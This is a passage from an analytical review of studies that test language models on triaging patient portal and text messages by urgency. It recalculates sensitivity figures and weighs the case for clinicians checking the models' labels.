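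The study by Anderson and colleagues provides the most direct support for the argument from delay because it measured time in working clinics. Most other studies measure only how often a model agrees with a physician's label. However, this was a prospective cohort study, not a randomised trial, so the routed conversations may have differed from the others in ways that affected speed. Both groups came from the same sites and weeks, which removes some possible differences, such as those caused by a holiday or a short-staffed clinic.

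The trial was also too small to establish safety. Kaiser's classifier in Northern California marked 7.6% of messages "emergent". At that rate, about 36 of the 469 routed conversations would have been urgent, and the model could have misrouted one or two of them without visibly changing the average speed.

### Tests against physicians' labels

Few clinics could label 40,000 messages, but Shifa and colleagues needed only 280, all from one hospital system in Illinois and labeled by its physicians. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o judged urgency correctly for 90% of them but got the full answer, both urgency and categories, right for only 24%. After fine-tuning, it was 97.5% accurate on urgency and 97.8% accurate on the full answer.

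The researchers split the messages into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every group had been used for testing. About 250 labelled messages were therefore enough to produce the jump. Much of it presumably came from learning how these physicians used their categories, since the original prompt defined "Other" differently than they did. Two older models built on biomedical and clinical text gained far less, reaching 39% and 43% on the full answer.

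This result is encouraging for a clinic that wants to adapt a model cheaply, but it is thin evidence of safety. An accuracy of 97.5% on 280 messages means seven urgency errors, and Shifa and colleagues don't report sensitivity, so readers can't tell how many of the errors were missed urgent messages and how many were false alarms. If 28 of the messages were urgent, for example, sensitivity could range from 75%, if all seven errors were misses, to 100%, if all were false alarms.

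The full-answer score is also, slightly oddly, higher than the 95.95% that the model scored on just one part of the answer, choosing between one category and several. This can happen because the researchers ran the tasks as separate experiments, but it's a reason not to treat the scores as precise to the decimal. They also did no subgroup analysis, having removed patients' identifying details to protect privacy. High accuracy on 280 messages from one hospital system could therefore hide poor results for patients who write differently from the majority.

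Mass General Brigham's epilepsy study offers much better evidence. *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance* (Yesil, 2026) notes that the journal version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. That version covers 1,303 messages, 800 more than the preprint. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages and that one model running on the hospital's own computers matched the cloud tools. The second result matters for privacy because a hospital can run such a model without sending patients' messages to an outside company.

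Zero misses in 134 urgent messages is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.7%. Even at that rate, GPT-5 would exceed the sensitivity of 0.94 that a model needed to replace the nurse in the earlier example. The preprint had one miss among 60 urgent messages, so the labels, the messages or the model's answers must have changed between the two versions. It would help to know whether the 134 include messages on which physicians disagreed, because in the preprint five of the six models caught every message that all five neurologists called urgent, but none caught every message that only a majority called urgent.

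High sensitivity comes with false alarms, and the preprint *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* shows how much their number varies. The counts below are calculated from its published rates, with the neurologists' majority vote as the reference label. Of the 503 messages, 60 were urgent.

| Model | Urgent messages missed (of 60) | False alarms (of 443) | Accuracy |
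|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 95 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 59 | 86.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout (local) | 11 | 53 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 13 | 50 | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (local) | 15 | 82 | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (local) | 26 | 23 | 90.3% |

A clinic that chose the most accurate model would pick GPT-OSS 20B, which missed 26 of the 60 urgent messages, more than any other model. With GPT-5, staff would open 154 flagged messages first and leave 349 for later, including one urgent message. That is a good tradeoff for a clinic that now reads everything in order of arrival. Under the invented waiting times used earlier, all six models would shorten the average wait in such a clinic, but only GPT-5 would match the nurse.

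The models had no examples to learn from and no access to the patient's chart or earlier messages, so a clinic that provided these might get better results. But the messages came from one specialist clinic between 2016 and early 2020, and only 12 of the 343 patients described in the preprint were Hispanic.

Moura Junior and colleagues call the models' screening comparable to that of fellowship-trained epilepsy neurologists. Their main results don't quite test this, because they compare each model with the panel's combined labels but don't compare any single neurologist with the other four. The five neurologists were unanimous on urgency for only about three-quarters of the messages, so individual neurologists would not have scored perfectly either. Supporters of automation can fairly ask critics to hold models and people to the same standard.

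### Ranking messages in pairs

Much of the worry about automatic sorting is that messages will end up in the wrong queue. A model can avoid this by changing only the order in which clinicians read their inbox. Gatto and colleagues built PMR-Bench, a set of 1,569 messages with more than 2,000 test pairs, to measure how well models order messages.

Their main method gives the model two messages, A and B, and asks whether the clinic should attend to B first. The software records the probability that the model answers "yes", then swaps the messages and asks again, because models can favour whichever message comes first. The message with the higher probability wins. The software compares every pair this way and sorts the inbox mainly by number of wins. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs, which take time to compare, but a clinic can run the comparisons overnight.

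The results on real messages are moderate. The best model, a fine-tuned version of Google's medical model MedGemma, correctly picked the more urgent message in 77% of 566 pairs from a regional US hospital, compared with 68% without fine-tuning and 50% for guessing. The models received each patient's diagnoses and medicines as well as the message. Accuracy was 92% on the 51 easy pairs, in which the messages were at least four levels apart on a six-level urgency scale, and 72% on hard pairs, which were one level apart. The best model therefore got about four of the easy pairs wrong, and such an error could place a patient who needs home remedies ahead of one who needs an ambulance.

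These scores are probably higher than the model would get on an unfiltered inbox. To build the test, Gatto and colleagues had a language model read both messages and the clinicians' replies, then decide which patient was more urgent. They did this twice, with different prompts, and kept a pair only if both checks found the order clear and agreed with the label. This removed pairs where the clinicians' replies did not make the order clear. Excluding messages of nearly equal urgency is a minor problem, because they can go in either order without much harm. But some of the unclear pairs may have included a serious case that the first clinician to reply had not yet recognised.

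On the other hand, the hospital's privacy rules kept the real messages on a secure machine with no internet access and a single graphics processor, so Gatto and colleagues could not test the largest commercial models on them. Clinicians also disagree about some pairs. Two who compared the same 20 pairs of invented messages agreed on 17 (85%), while the best model's accuracy on the full invented set was 73%. Twenty pairs are too few for a firm comparison, but they don't support the idea that these models rank messages as well as a specialist does.

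Reordering may also make patients with low-urgency messages wait longer than usual for an answer, because those messages can keep falling to the bottom as new ones arrive. Gatto and colleagues suggest factoring time in the inbox into the ranking.

### Borderline and misleading cases

Ordinary inboxes contain few emergencies that look harmless, so some researchers write test cases. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short cases in Chinese, half describing patients who needed to go to an emergency department immediately. Some cases included reassuring wording, a patient who played down the symptoms, or a relative's wrong guess about the cause. Others resembled an emergency but weren't one. The researchers submitted each case three times to six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8-MAX, and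 collected 900 replies. Two urologists sorted the replies into emergency care, routine outpatient care and home observation, and a third expert settled disagreements.

The models chose the right level in 89.1% of all replies and in 98.7% of replies to emergencies (444 of 450). Four of the six models sent every emergency to the emergency department, while Kimi 3.0 missed one in 75 replies and Claude Opus 4.8 missed five in 75. For the other cases, each model chose the emergency department in at most 4% of replies, so the models didn't achieve this accuracy by calling everything an emergency. These results favour automation for a clinic whose main fear is a missed emergency.

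The models were much less reliable at separating outpatient care from home observation. They correctly labelled between 51.5% and 87.9% of the home-observation cases, and the percentages imply that only 11 of the 50 cases belonged in that group. Of the 44 replies that under-triaged a patient, 38 recommended home observation for someone who should have had an appointment. Those errors matter more in a portal inbox than in this test, because few portal messages describe an emergency and a large share require a choice between an appointment and advice.

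A model can miss an emergency even when the patient supplies the relevant facts. In one of the missed emergencies, a 58-year-old with diabetes reported numbness and swelling around the perineum, a slight fever and no improvement with ointment. These symptoms could be the start of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly and needs surgery. Claude Opus 4.8 attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and advised a routine visit "today or tomorrow".

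The urologists rated 3.1% of all replies as dangerous, but not all of these were sorting errors. In one case, two models correctly sent a patient to the emergency department but added instructions for a painful procedure that only a clinician should attempt, which a system that outputs only a label can't do.

Supporters of automation often expect a model to be more consistent than a rotating team of staff. Cai and colleagues collected three answers to each case from each model. All three agreed for 96% of cases with Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, but for only 78% with Claude Opus 4.8. The study used the public web versions with default settings, which allow some randomness. A hospital can fix those settings for many models, and Moura Junior and colleagues got repeatable answers by doing so. Cai and colleagues conclude that human review is still necessary.

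### Recalculating a sensitivity of 97.62%

Nguyen, Lee and colleagues presented *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages* at a cancer research meeting in April 2026. Their model processed 10,683 messages from 2,287 patients with blood cancers at one centre of the Southern California Permanente Medical Group. It marked messages urgent if the symptoms called for a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours. The abstract reports a sensitivity of 97.62% and a specificity of 84.48%, and concludes that the system "reliably categorized" messages. No fuller report seems to have followed. The medical group also runs a separate message sorter, which TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes.

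The reported sensitivity of 97.62% is inconsistent with the test's apparent size of more than 10,000 messages, 433 of them urgent. Catching 422 of the urgent messages would give a sensitivity of 97.46%, and catching 423 would give 97.69%.

The reported figures exactly fit a much smaller sample. A sensitivity of 97.62% is 41 out of 42, and a specificity of 84.48% is 49 out of 58. These counts also give the abstract's F1 score of 89.13% and its AUROC of 91.05%. AUROC measures how well a system separates two groups, and for a yes-or-no label it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. Multiples of these counts would fit too, but the published margin of error for specificity is about as wide as 58 messages would produce.

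The model flagged 50 of the checked messages (41 correctly and 9 as false alarms) and left 50 unflagged (49 correctly and 1 in error). The abstract mentions a "stratified sample", so clinicians most likely chose to check 50 messages from each group. If so, 433 is the number of messages that the model flagged.

A sample like that is sensible for checking how many flags are correct, but it badly distorts sensitivity because half of the checked messages were flagged, compared with 4% of all messages. Each flagged message in the sample stands for about 9 real ones, and each unflagged message stands for 205. Scaling up the counts to match gives a very different estimate of sensitivity.

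| | Checked sample | All 10,683 messages (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and urgent | 41 | 355 |
| Flagged but not urgent | 9 | 78 |
| Urgent but not flagged | 1 | 205 |
| Neither urgent nor flagged | 49 | 10,045 |

The model would have caught about 355 urgent messages and missed about 205, for a sensitivity near 63%. Its specificity would be about 99%, much higher than the published figure. These figures are inferred from the abstract's percentages, and Nguyen and colleagues could confirm or refute them by publishing their counts.

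Even if the inference is right, the 63% estimate is very rough because it depends on a single missed message. One miss in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 10.7%. Among 10,250 unflagged messages, that means between 5 and roughly 1,090 missed urgent ones, and a sensitivity between about 25% and 99%. At 63%, the model would still shorten waits in the invented clinic that reads messages in order of arrival, but it would be a poor replacement for the nurse.

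The epilepsy study avoids this problem, at least in the preprint, because the neurologists labelled every message in a random sample, whether or not a model had flagged it. An oncology department could get a usable estimate of sensitivity with less work by checking more of the unflagged messages. If clinicians read 500 of them and found ten urgent ones, the miss rate would be the same 2%, but the plausible range for sensitivity would narrow to between about 49% and 78%. Reading them would take a little over four hours at half a minute each.

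## The case for a clinician checking the model's labels

Most researchers who test models on patient messages, including some who report very good results, still want a clinician to check the labels. Their argument has four premises:

1. Missing an urgent message can do permanent harm, while a false alarm costs a few minutes of somebody's time.
2. The fact that settles how urgent a message is often isn't in the message.
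3. A model that does well on one group's messages may do badly on another's.
4. Somebody has to be able to question the patient and answer for the decision.

If all four hold, a clinician should see each label before it determines who reads the message and when. The most striking evidence, mainly from a study of text messages sent by people on Medicaid, is that good results may not carry over to other patients.

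### 2,000 text messages from Medicaid patients

Basu and colleagues collected 2,000 messages that 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio sent to their care network between January 2023 and November 2025. Physicians found a hazard in 165 of the messages. The hazards included heart and neurological symptoms, problems in pregnancy, drug use, mental health symptoms and dangers in the patient's surroundings.

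Each system had to decide whether a single message described a hazard, without the chart or any earlier conversation. The prompt told the three language models to put patient safety first and to lean towards escalation. In a second run, software picked eight similar messages from 1,280 others that physicians had labelled and added them, with their labels, to the prompt. The study also tested keyword rules, simpler classifiers trained on local messages, and the network's existing decision-support system.

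| System | Hazards caught (of 165) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 1,835) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 0.321 | 252 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 0.297 | 237 | 0.871 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0.018 | 10 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved examples | 43 | 0.261 | 205 | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with retrieved examples | 36 | 0.218 | 151 | 0.918 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with retrieved examples | 4 | 0.024 | 37 | 0.980 |
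| Keyword rules | 10 | 0.061 | 32 | 0.983 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 160 | 0.970 | 1,665 | 0.093 |
| Network's own controller | 154 | 0.933 | 1,674 | 0.088 |

The last two systems caught nearly every hazard, but only by flagging 91% of all messages. No system came near the study's standard for working without a physician, which was 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity.

Combining systems didn't help enough. The researchers tried 217 ensembles, which combine the votes or scores of several systems. The best balanced one flagged a message when at least three of the 13 systems did, and it reached a sensitivity of 0.685 and a specificity of 0.575. The best single system, at its most balanced threshold, reached a sensitivity of 0.594 and a specificity of 0.592. The researchers also tried 156 cascades, which flag a message only if two systems agree to flag it. This reduces false alarms,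 but a cascade can't catch more hazards than the weaker of its two systems. The only set-ups that caught enough hazards sent most of the messages to a clinician.

Claude left 1,714 messages unflagged, and 116 of them contained a hazard. That is about one in 15, only slightly lower than the one in 12 across the whole inbox. A clinician who checked only the flagged messages would miss all 116, so the check has to cover unflagged messages too.

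Whether a clinic could accept these misses depends on how it weighs them against false alarms. Basu and colleagues trained the network's controller to treat a miss as 25 times as bad. At that weight, Claude's errors total 3,137 (116 × 25 + 237), compared with 1,835 if someone read every message promptly. Claude's sorting is better than prompt reading only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than about 5 times as bad. This range is narrow, given that the hazards include heart symptoms and overdoses.

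### The same models on scripted cases

Retrieved examples helped all three models catch more hazards in the study's 41 physician-written scenarios, but on the real messages they lowered sensitivity for GPT-5.5 and Claude and left Gemini's almost unchanged. Of the 27 scenarios that contained a hazard, GPT-5.5 caught 23 without retrieved examples, Claude caught 22 and Gemini caught 8. With retrieved examples, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught all 27, a sensitivity of 1.000, and Gemini caught 20. A hospital that had tested only on these scenarios might reasonably have concluded that retrieval had solved the problem.

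A perfect score of 27 out of 27 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 87%. The published F1 scores imply that Claude raised false alarms on 6 of the 14 harmless scenarios (43%), compared with 13% of the harmless real messages. Claude was therefore much more likely to flag a scripted case, whether hazardous or harmless. That difference explains only part of the fall in sensitivity, because the gap between how often Claude flagged hazards and how often it flagged harmless messages also shrank, from 39 percentage points to 17.

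Basu and colleagues point to the patients' language. The real messages had a lower average reading level than the scripted ones (US school grade 4.6 versus 5.8), and more of them contained colloquialisms (59% versus 20%). But the scripted messages had more abbreviations and nearly four times as many references that a reader has to infer from context, so the real messages weren't harder to read in every respect. The retrieved examples were also real messages from the same network. If colloquialisms were the main obstacle, one would expect those examples to help more with real messages than with scripted ones.

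Retrieval made GPT-5.5 and Claude flag fewer of the real messages. Both models produced fewer false alarms but also fewer correct flags, and the share of Claude's flags that were correct rose slightly, from 17% to 19%. The retrieved examples seem to have raised these two models' threshold for flagging without making them much better at identifying which messages needed a flag.

### How far to trust the low scores

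Missing information in the patients' messages does not explain the misses well. As far as the article describes the labelling, the physicians judged the messages themselves, and they agreed closely on which were hazardous (kappa 0.82). If the messages had left out the deciding facts, the physicians should have disagreed much more. The counts in the table imply a kappa of only 0.13 between Claude's answers and the final labels.

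Disagreement among the physicians doesn't explain the hazards Claude missed either. The article reports that all three physicians called the 1,835 harmless messages harmless. If so, a kappa of 0.82 implies that they split two to one on about 70 of the 165 hazards. Even if all 49 of Claude's correct flags were among the other 95 or so, it would have caught only about half of the hazards on which all three physicians agreed.

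A more plausible explanation is that the models and the physicians used different criteria. The physicians worked from a fixed list of hazard categories. The article describes the models' prompt as "safety-augmented" but doesn't state whether it included that list or any definition of a hazard. A model screening for medical emergencies might not flag a message about failed heating, while a physician might file it under environmental hazards. Gemini's result is especially hard to attribute to slang, because the model was told to lean towards escalation and flagged only 13 of 2,000 messages.

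There is some evidence against this explanation too. Eight labelled examples should have shown the models roughly what the physicians meant, but adding them didn't raise sensitivity much for any of the three. The classifiers, which learned directly from the physicians' labels, also did poorly. The best had an AUROC of 0.606, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But they were trained on only 570 messages, which would contain about 50 hazards if hazards were as common there as in the test set. That is very few examples to learn from, especially with so many kinds of hazard.

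The researchers tuned a second version of the network's controller for high sensitivity, but it caught only 4 of 165 hazards, which suggests a problem with thresholds. They attribute the poor calibration to differences between the tuning and test messages. Such a large failure is surprising, though, because both sets came from the same network and the same three years.

The author team also has ties to the deployed system, and the article lists the company Waymark among its affiliations. A poor result for outside models could benefit a team with its own system to offer. But the counts don't favor that system. The word-frequency classifier, a much simpler method, caught six more hazards than the network's controller and raised nine fewer false alarms. The article still recommends the controller, "or an equivalently threshold-tuned" classifier, as the first stage of its proposed arrangement.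 The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the recommendation than the counts.

Newer models have since replaced all three language models, and a sorter with access to the chart or the earlier conversation might do better. The patients were also unusual among people on Medicaid. They averaged about four emergency department visits a year, roughly four times the national figure for adults on Medicaid, and only 3.7% were Hispanic, compared with 29% nationally. The study is good evidence that a capable model can fail badly in a particular clinic with a particular prompt, but weaker evidence about how well the best models could sort Medicaid patients' messages if told exactly what to look for.

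### Four levels of urgency

Flagging hazards is a yes-or-no task, but many clinics need to know whether a patient should stay at home, book an appointment, hear from a clinician within two days or go to an emergency department. Zhou and Li tested models on this four-way choice, using 300 inquiries that patients had sent to a public medical website. The best of six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 12 labelled examples in its prompt, scored a macro-F1 of 0.475, with a plausible range of 0.413 to 0.532. BioBERT, an older model that the researchers trained for the task, scored 0.378.

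Haiku did best on emergencies (F1 0.557) and, like the other leading models, worst on review within 24 to 48 hours (0.341). The second result is a serious weakness for sorting an inbox, because a patient with an obvious emergency may go straight to hospital, while a worsening infection is the kind of problem a patient might report in a message.

A model can have a macro-F1 below 0.5 and still identify nearly all the patients who need prompt care. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 was only 0.404, but of the 63 inquiries that called for a clinician within two days or for emergency care, it put 62 in one of those two levels. None of the four leading models placed an emergency two or more levels too low. A clinic that only wanted to separate the top two levels from the rest might find GPT-4o-mini useful, provided that it could handle the false alarms.

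Haiku labelled 17 of the 26 emergencies correctly and put the other nine one level down, which means a callback within 48 hours. That delay is dangerous for a patient with stroke symptoms. Zhou and Li conclude that the models can help to prioritise messages for people but shouldn't work alone.

Their reference labels are weaker than those in the Medicaid study, because the two researchers who revised 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's first labels were not clinicians. Some results suggest that these reviewers mostly lowered the urgency. In the 300 inquiries they reviewed, 12% were labeled urgent and 48% self-care, compared with 27% and 29% in a separate set of 700 from the same pool that kept the model's labels. If the reviewers underrated the urgency, some of the models' "false alarms" were correct.

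The examples in the prompt, which Zhou and Li chose as clear cases, raise the same doubt. One comes from a patient with three past heart attacks who gets a tight chest and becomes breathless on lying down, and who couldn't go back to bed for several hours the night before. It is labelled urgent review, not emergency. Many doctors would probably want that patient seen sooner. A model that copied this example would score well on the test but might still give bad advice.

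All six models were also small or cheap, so their scores are weak evidence about how the most capable systems would perform. The study supports checking mainly because the models were unreliable on the middle levels, where the two researchers also had to keep refining their own rules. A clinician's opinion would be useful there, though clinicians might also disagree with one another.

### The ChatGPT Health test and a reply to it

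The most widely reported evidence of missed emergencies concerns a consumer product whose answers no clinician reviews. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health tool in the week of its launch for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 resulting vignettes (short written cases) under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

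ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four triage levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it under-triaged the patient, each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 65% of responses for patients who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged them, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment.

Those 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which described either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One asthma response described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" and then played it down. In a further test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of the 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The 52% figure is therefore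 a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general. The results better support the conclusion that it recognised textbook emergencies but was unreliable when the danger lay in how an illness was developing.

The test also gives some reason to doubt that misses come from missing facts. Adding objective findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, but mostly because the model rated patients who weren't very ill as less urgent. The model under-triaged 56% of emergencies with the extra findings and 47% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

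Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University (2026) then examined how much of the result came from the format of the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they ran the same 60 vignettes through six other models. They presented the cases in their original wording or in wording more like a patient's, and had the models either choose a letter for the level of care or answer in their own words. Two language models then converted the free answers into letters.

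| Wording and answer format | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Every free-text "miss" was one urgency level too low, and many of the answers were conditional. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. The scoring reduced this to "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A physician on the research team considered the sampled answers to these cases appropriate and safe. Equating such advice with telling the patient to wait two days would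 be harsh.

The reply weakens the headline figure, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. In the asthma case with symptoms only, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and in 2 of 12 with patient-style wording and a lettered answer. The physician doubted that this patient needed the emergency department, so the dispute is partly about medicine. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get ChatGPT Health in their region, and they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the model's advice from a change in how it is scored. An earlier experiment of theirs, with different cases, had the opposite result. GPT-5.2 sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 25 of 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter.

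The last row of the table is the closest match for a clinic that sorts messages, because its software also turns a patient's own words into a single label. An under-triage rate of 21% on emergencies is much better than 52%, but it would be a good reason by itself to have somebody check the labels. Because the rate again rests on four vignettes, a clinic can't use it to predict how many emergencies would be missed.

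### Why the favourable and unfavourable studies disagree

Models as similar as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 missed anywhere from one of 60 urgent messages to 112 of 165. The table compares the main tests. "Urgent" includes any message that needed a clinician within about two days, or that the study called urgent, hazardous or high-risk.

| Test | Text | Share urgent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* | Simulated messages | 67% | ChatGPT right on 93% |
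| Linzmayer and colleagues | Posts, chats and written cases, with unclear ones removed | 65% | Claude Opus 4.7 right on 85% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | Prepared respiratory scenarios | 33% | ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases |
| Zhou and Li | Real online inquiries | 21% | Best macro-F1 0.475 |
| Epilepsy clinic preprint | Real portal messages | 12% | GPT-5 missed 1 of 60 urgent messages |
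| Basu and colleagues | Real text messages | 8% | GPT-5.5 missed 112 of 165 hazards |

The nephrology test used equal numbers of non-urgent, urgent and emergency messages. Urgent messages are rarer in a real inbox, so a model's flags would be less trustworthy there than in the test. But the high share of urgent messages can't directly explain the misses, because sensitivity depends only on how the model labels the urgent messages.

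Scripted text better explains some of those. People who write test cases usually include the symptoms that make a case urgent, and researchers had set the reference levels for the respiratory study's scenarios in advance. Even so, under-triage of high-risk cases in that study ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1, so prepared cases don't guarantee a good result.

Removing unclear cases can matter just as much. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, combined 914 cases from five existing collections and had five emergency physicians rate most of them. The physicians disagreed substantially on 217 cases, and for another 170 the agreed label covered two neighbouring levels of urgency. The accuracy scores leave out both groups, so Claude Opus 4.7's 85% covers only 527 of the 914 cases. Among 362 posts that patients had written on a Reddit medical forum, only 180 had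 a single clear level. For the other half, the physicians either disagreed or accepted two levels, which is the best support for the claim that a message alone often isn't enough to determine its urgency.

On the 217 disputed cases, the researchers compared how much each model's answers varied over five runs with how much the physicians' ratings varied. No model closely matched the physicians' variation, and the models' answers were generally more uniform. A clinic that saw only the model's label would get little warning that five doctors might have disagreed.

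Training on local data probably explains much of GPT-4o's high accuracy on the Illinois messages. The Medicaid study didn't fine-tune its language models, but its classifiers were trained on local labels and still performed poorly. Local training is therefore worth trying, but a clinic can't assume it will work, particularly if the clinic has only a few dozen urgent messages to train on.

None of these explanations accounts for the difference between the epilepsy and Medicaid studies. Both used real messages, kept the disputed ones and had physicians label them, and neither fine-tuned its language models. The shares of urgent messages were also similar. But the epilepsy messages came from a single specialty, where urgent problems are presumably less varied, and the neurologists labeling them had written examples of what counted as urgent. The Medicaid study covered topics as varied as pregnancy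 and drug use, and had already removed the purely administrative messages, which are easiest to mark as non-urgent. Removing them makes false alarms more likely, but it doesn't explain why the models missed urgent messages.

The wording of the task may be the most important difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3 of 165 hazards in the Medicaid study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the same model with a prompt that spelled out four levels of care. It gave an accepted answer 81% of the time, and with the original prompt it sent both ketoacidosis cases to the emergency department in every run. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 70% of the Medicaid hazards but under-triaged only 7% of AcuityBench's clear cases when it had to choose among four defined levels. The cases also differ, so these results don't prove that the wording is responsible. Running one model with one prompt on both the epilepsy and the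 Medicaid messages would be a much better test.

Until somebody does that, supporters of review have a strong practical argument. A clinic can't tell from published scores which of these studies its own inbox will resemble. It can find out by having clinicians label a sample of its messages, including ones the model didn't flag, but this already requires clinicians to check the model's work.

### Asking the patient and answering for the decision

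A clinician who checks labels needs the time and means to open the chart or contact the patient, because rereading a message won't reveal a fact the patient left out. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the useful missing fact was a glucose reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a person with established type 1 diabetes would normally have one available, so a short phone call could settle whether the label was right.

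Software can also ask patients questions. In the same study, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient, and 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't have. A sorter that returns only a label can't pass on these questions or conditions, but a clinic could build one that writes back to the patient. The need for more information therefore doesn't by itself show that a clinician must ask for it. The case for a clinician is stronger when the patient doesn't reply, or when the reply makes the situation less clear, because somebody then has to decide how much risk to accept.

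Responsibility doesn't always require checking every result either. The autonomous eye-disease detector that Basu and colleagues took as their example works without a physician confirming each reading, after a trial in which it reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above targets set in advance. A clinic could similarly take responsibility for a message sorter by showing that the sorter meets a standard and monitoring it afterwards. None of the systems in the Medicaid study met such a standard, and the epilepsy results, though much better, come from a single clinic's old messages.

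The case for review also assumes that the reviewer will notice the model's mistakes. Basu and colleagues and Zhou and Li both estimate what review could achieve by assuming that clinicians correctly label every message they review. Neither study had clinicians check the models' labels during ordinary work, with a full inbox and a suggested answer already on the screen.

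## The case that human checking misses too many errors

Some critics doubt that a clinician checking a model's work will correct the messages it mislabels. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues about AI oversight in general that reviewers can't correct errors they can't see. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, asks whether doctors can still do the checking that US medical boards hold them responsible for.

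For a mislabelled message, review helps only if somebody sees the message in time, notices that the label is wrong and then changes it. If a model misses *M* urgent messages, the number still missed after review is

*M* × (1 − *s* × *n* × *c*)

where *s* is the share that staff see in time, *n* is the share of those whose wrong label they notice, and *c* is the share of noticed errors that they correct. A team that sees 80% of the messages in time, notices 70% of the wrong labels and corrects 90% of those sounds competent, but it rescues only half of the missed messages.

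### When staff read only the flagged messages

In every 1,000 messages, a system that exactly meets the Medicaid study's standard for working without a physician flags 66 urgent ones and misses 16.5. If staff read only the flagged messages, they cannot catch the 16.5, however skilled they are, and they can add to the misses by dismissing some of the 66.

Basu and colleagues propose an arrangement in which software flags 729 of every 1,000 messages for a clinician and leaves 12.0 hazards unflagged. They count the other 70.5 hazards as caught, which assumes that the clinician recognises every one, although nine in ten of the flagged messages are false alarms. If clinicians wrongly dismissed 10% of the flagged hazards, the total missed would rise to about 19. The limit under the study's standard is 16.5, which the arrangement would exceed if clinicians dismissed more than roughly 6%.

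Most clinics eventually read the unflagged messages. But if a quarter of the 16.5 patients need a clinician before anyone reads their messages, review comes too late for about four of them, even if the reviewer catches every error.

### When staff read everything

If staff read every message promptly, with the model's label on the screen, and overturn 60% of the wrong "non-urgent" labels, they correct 9.9 of the 16.5 and miss 6.6. The table shows how the number missed changes with the share that staff overturn. It also includes GPT-5.5, which missed 56 hazards per 1,000 Medicaid messages.

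| Wrong "non-urgent" labels overturned | Still missed, system at the standard | Still missed, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5 | 56.0 |
| 30% | 11.6 | 39.2 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 22.4 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 5.6 |

These figures assume that the reviewers never downgrade a message that the model correctly marked urgent.

Whether 6.6 missed hazards per 1,000 messages is too many depends on how many a person would miss without the model. In the Medicaid study, the three physicians disagreed on roughly 70 of the 165 hazards, and each time one of them called the message harmless. As a rough estimate, the average physician therefore missed about 14% of the hazards, or 11.7 per 1,000 messages. The rate in ordinary practice is probably higher, because each physician's own vote counted towards the majority that judged each message, and none was working through a full inbox.

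6.6 looks good compared with that figure. To match a physician reading alone, a reviewer would need to overturn only about 30% of the wrong labels from a system that met the standard, but 79% of those from GPT-5.5. The case that human checking misses too many errors is therefore strongest when the model is weak, which is also when a clinic most needs the checking to work.

### Automation bias

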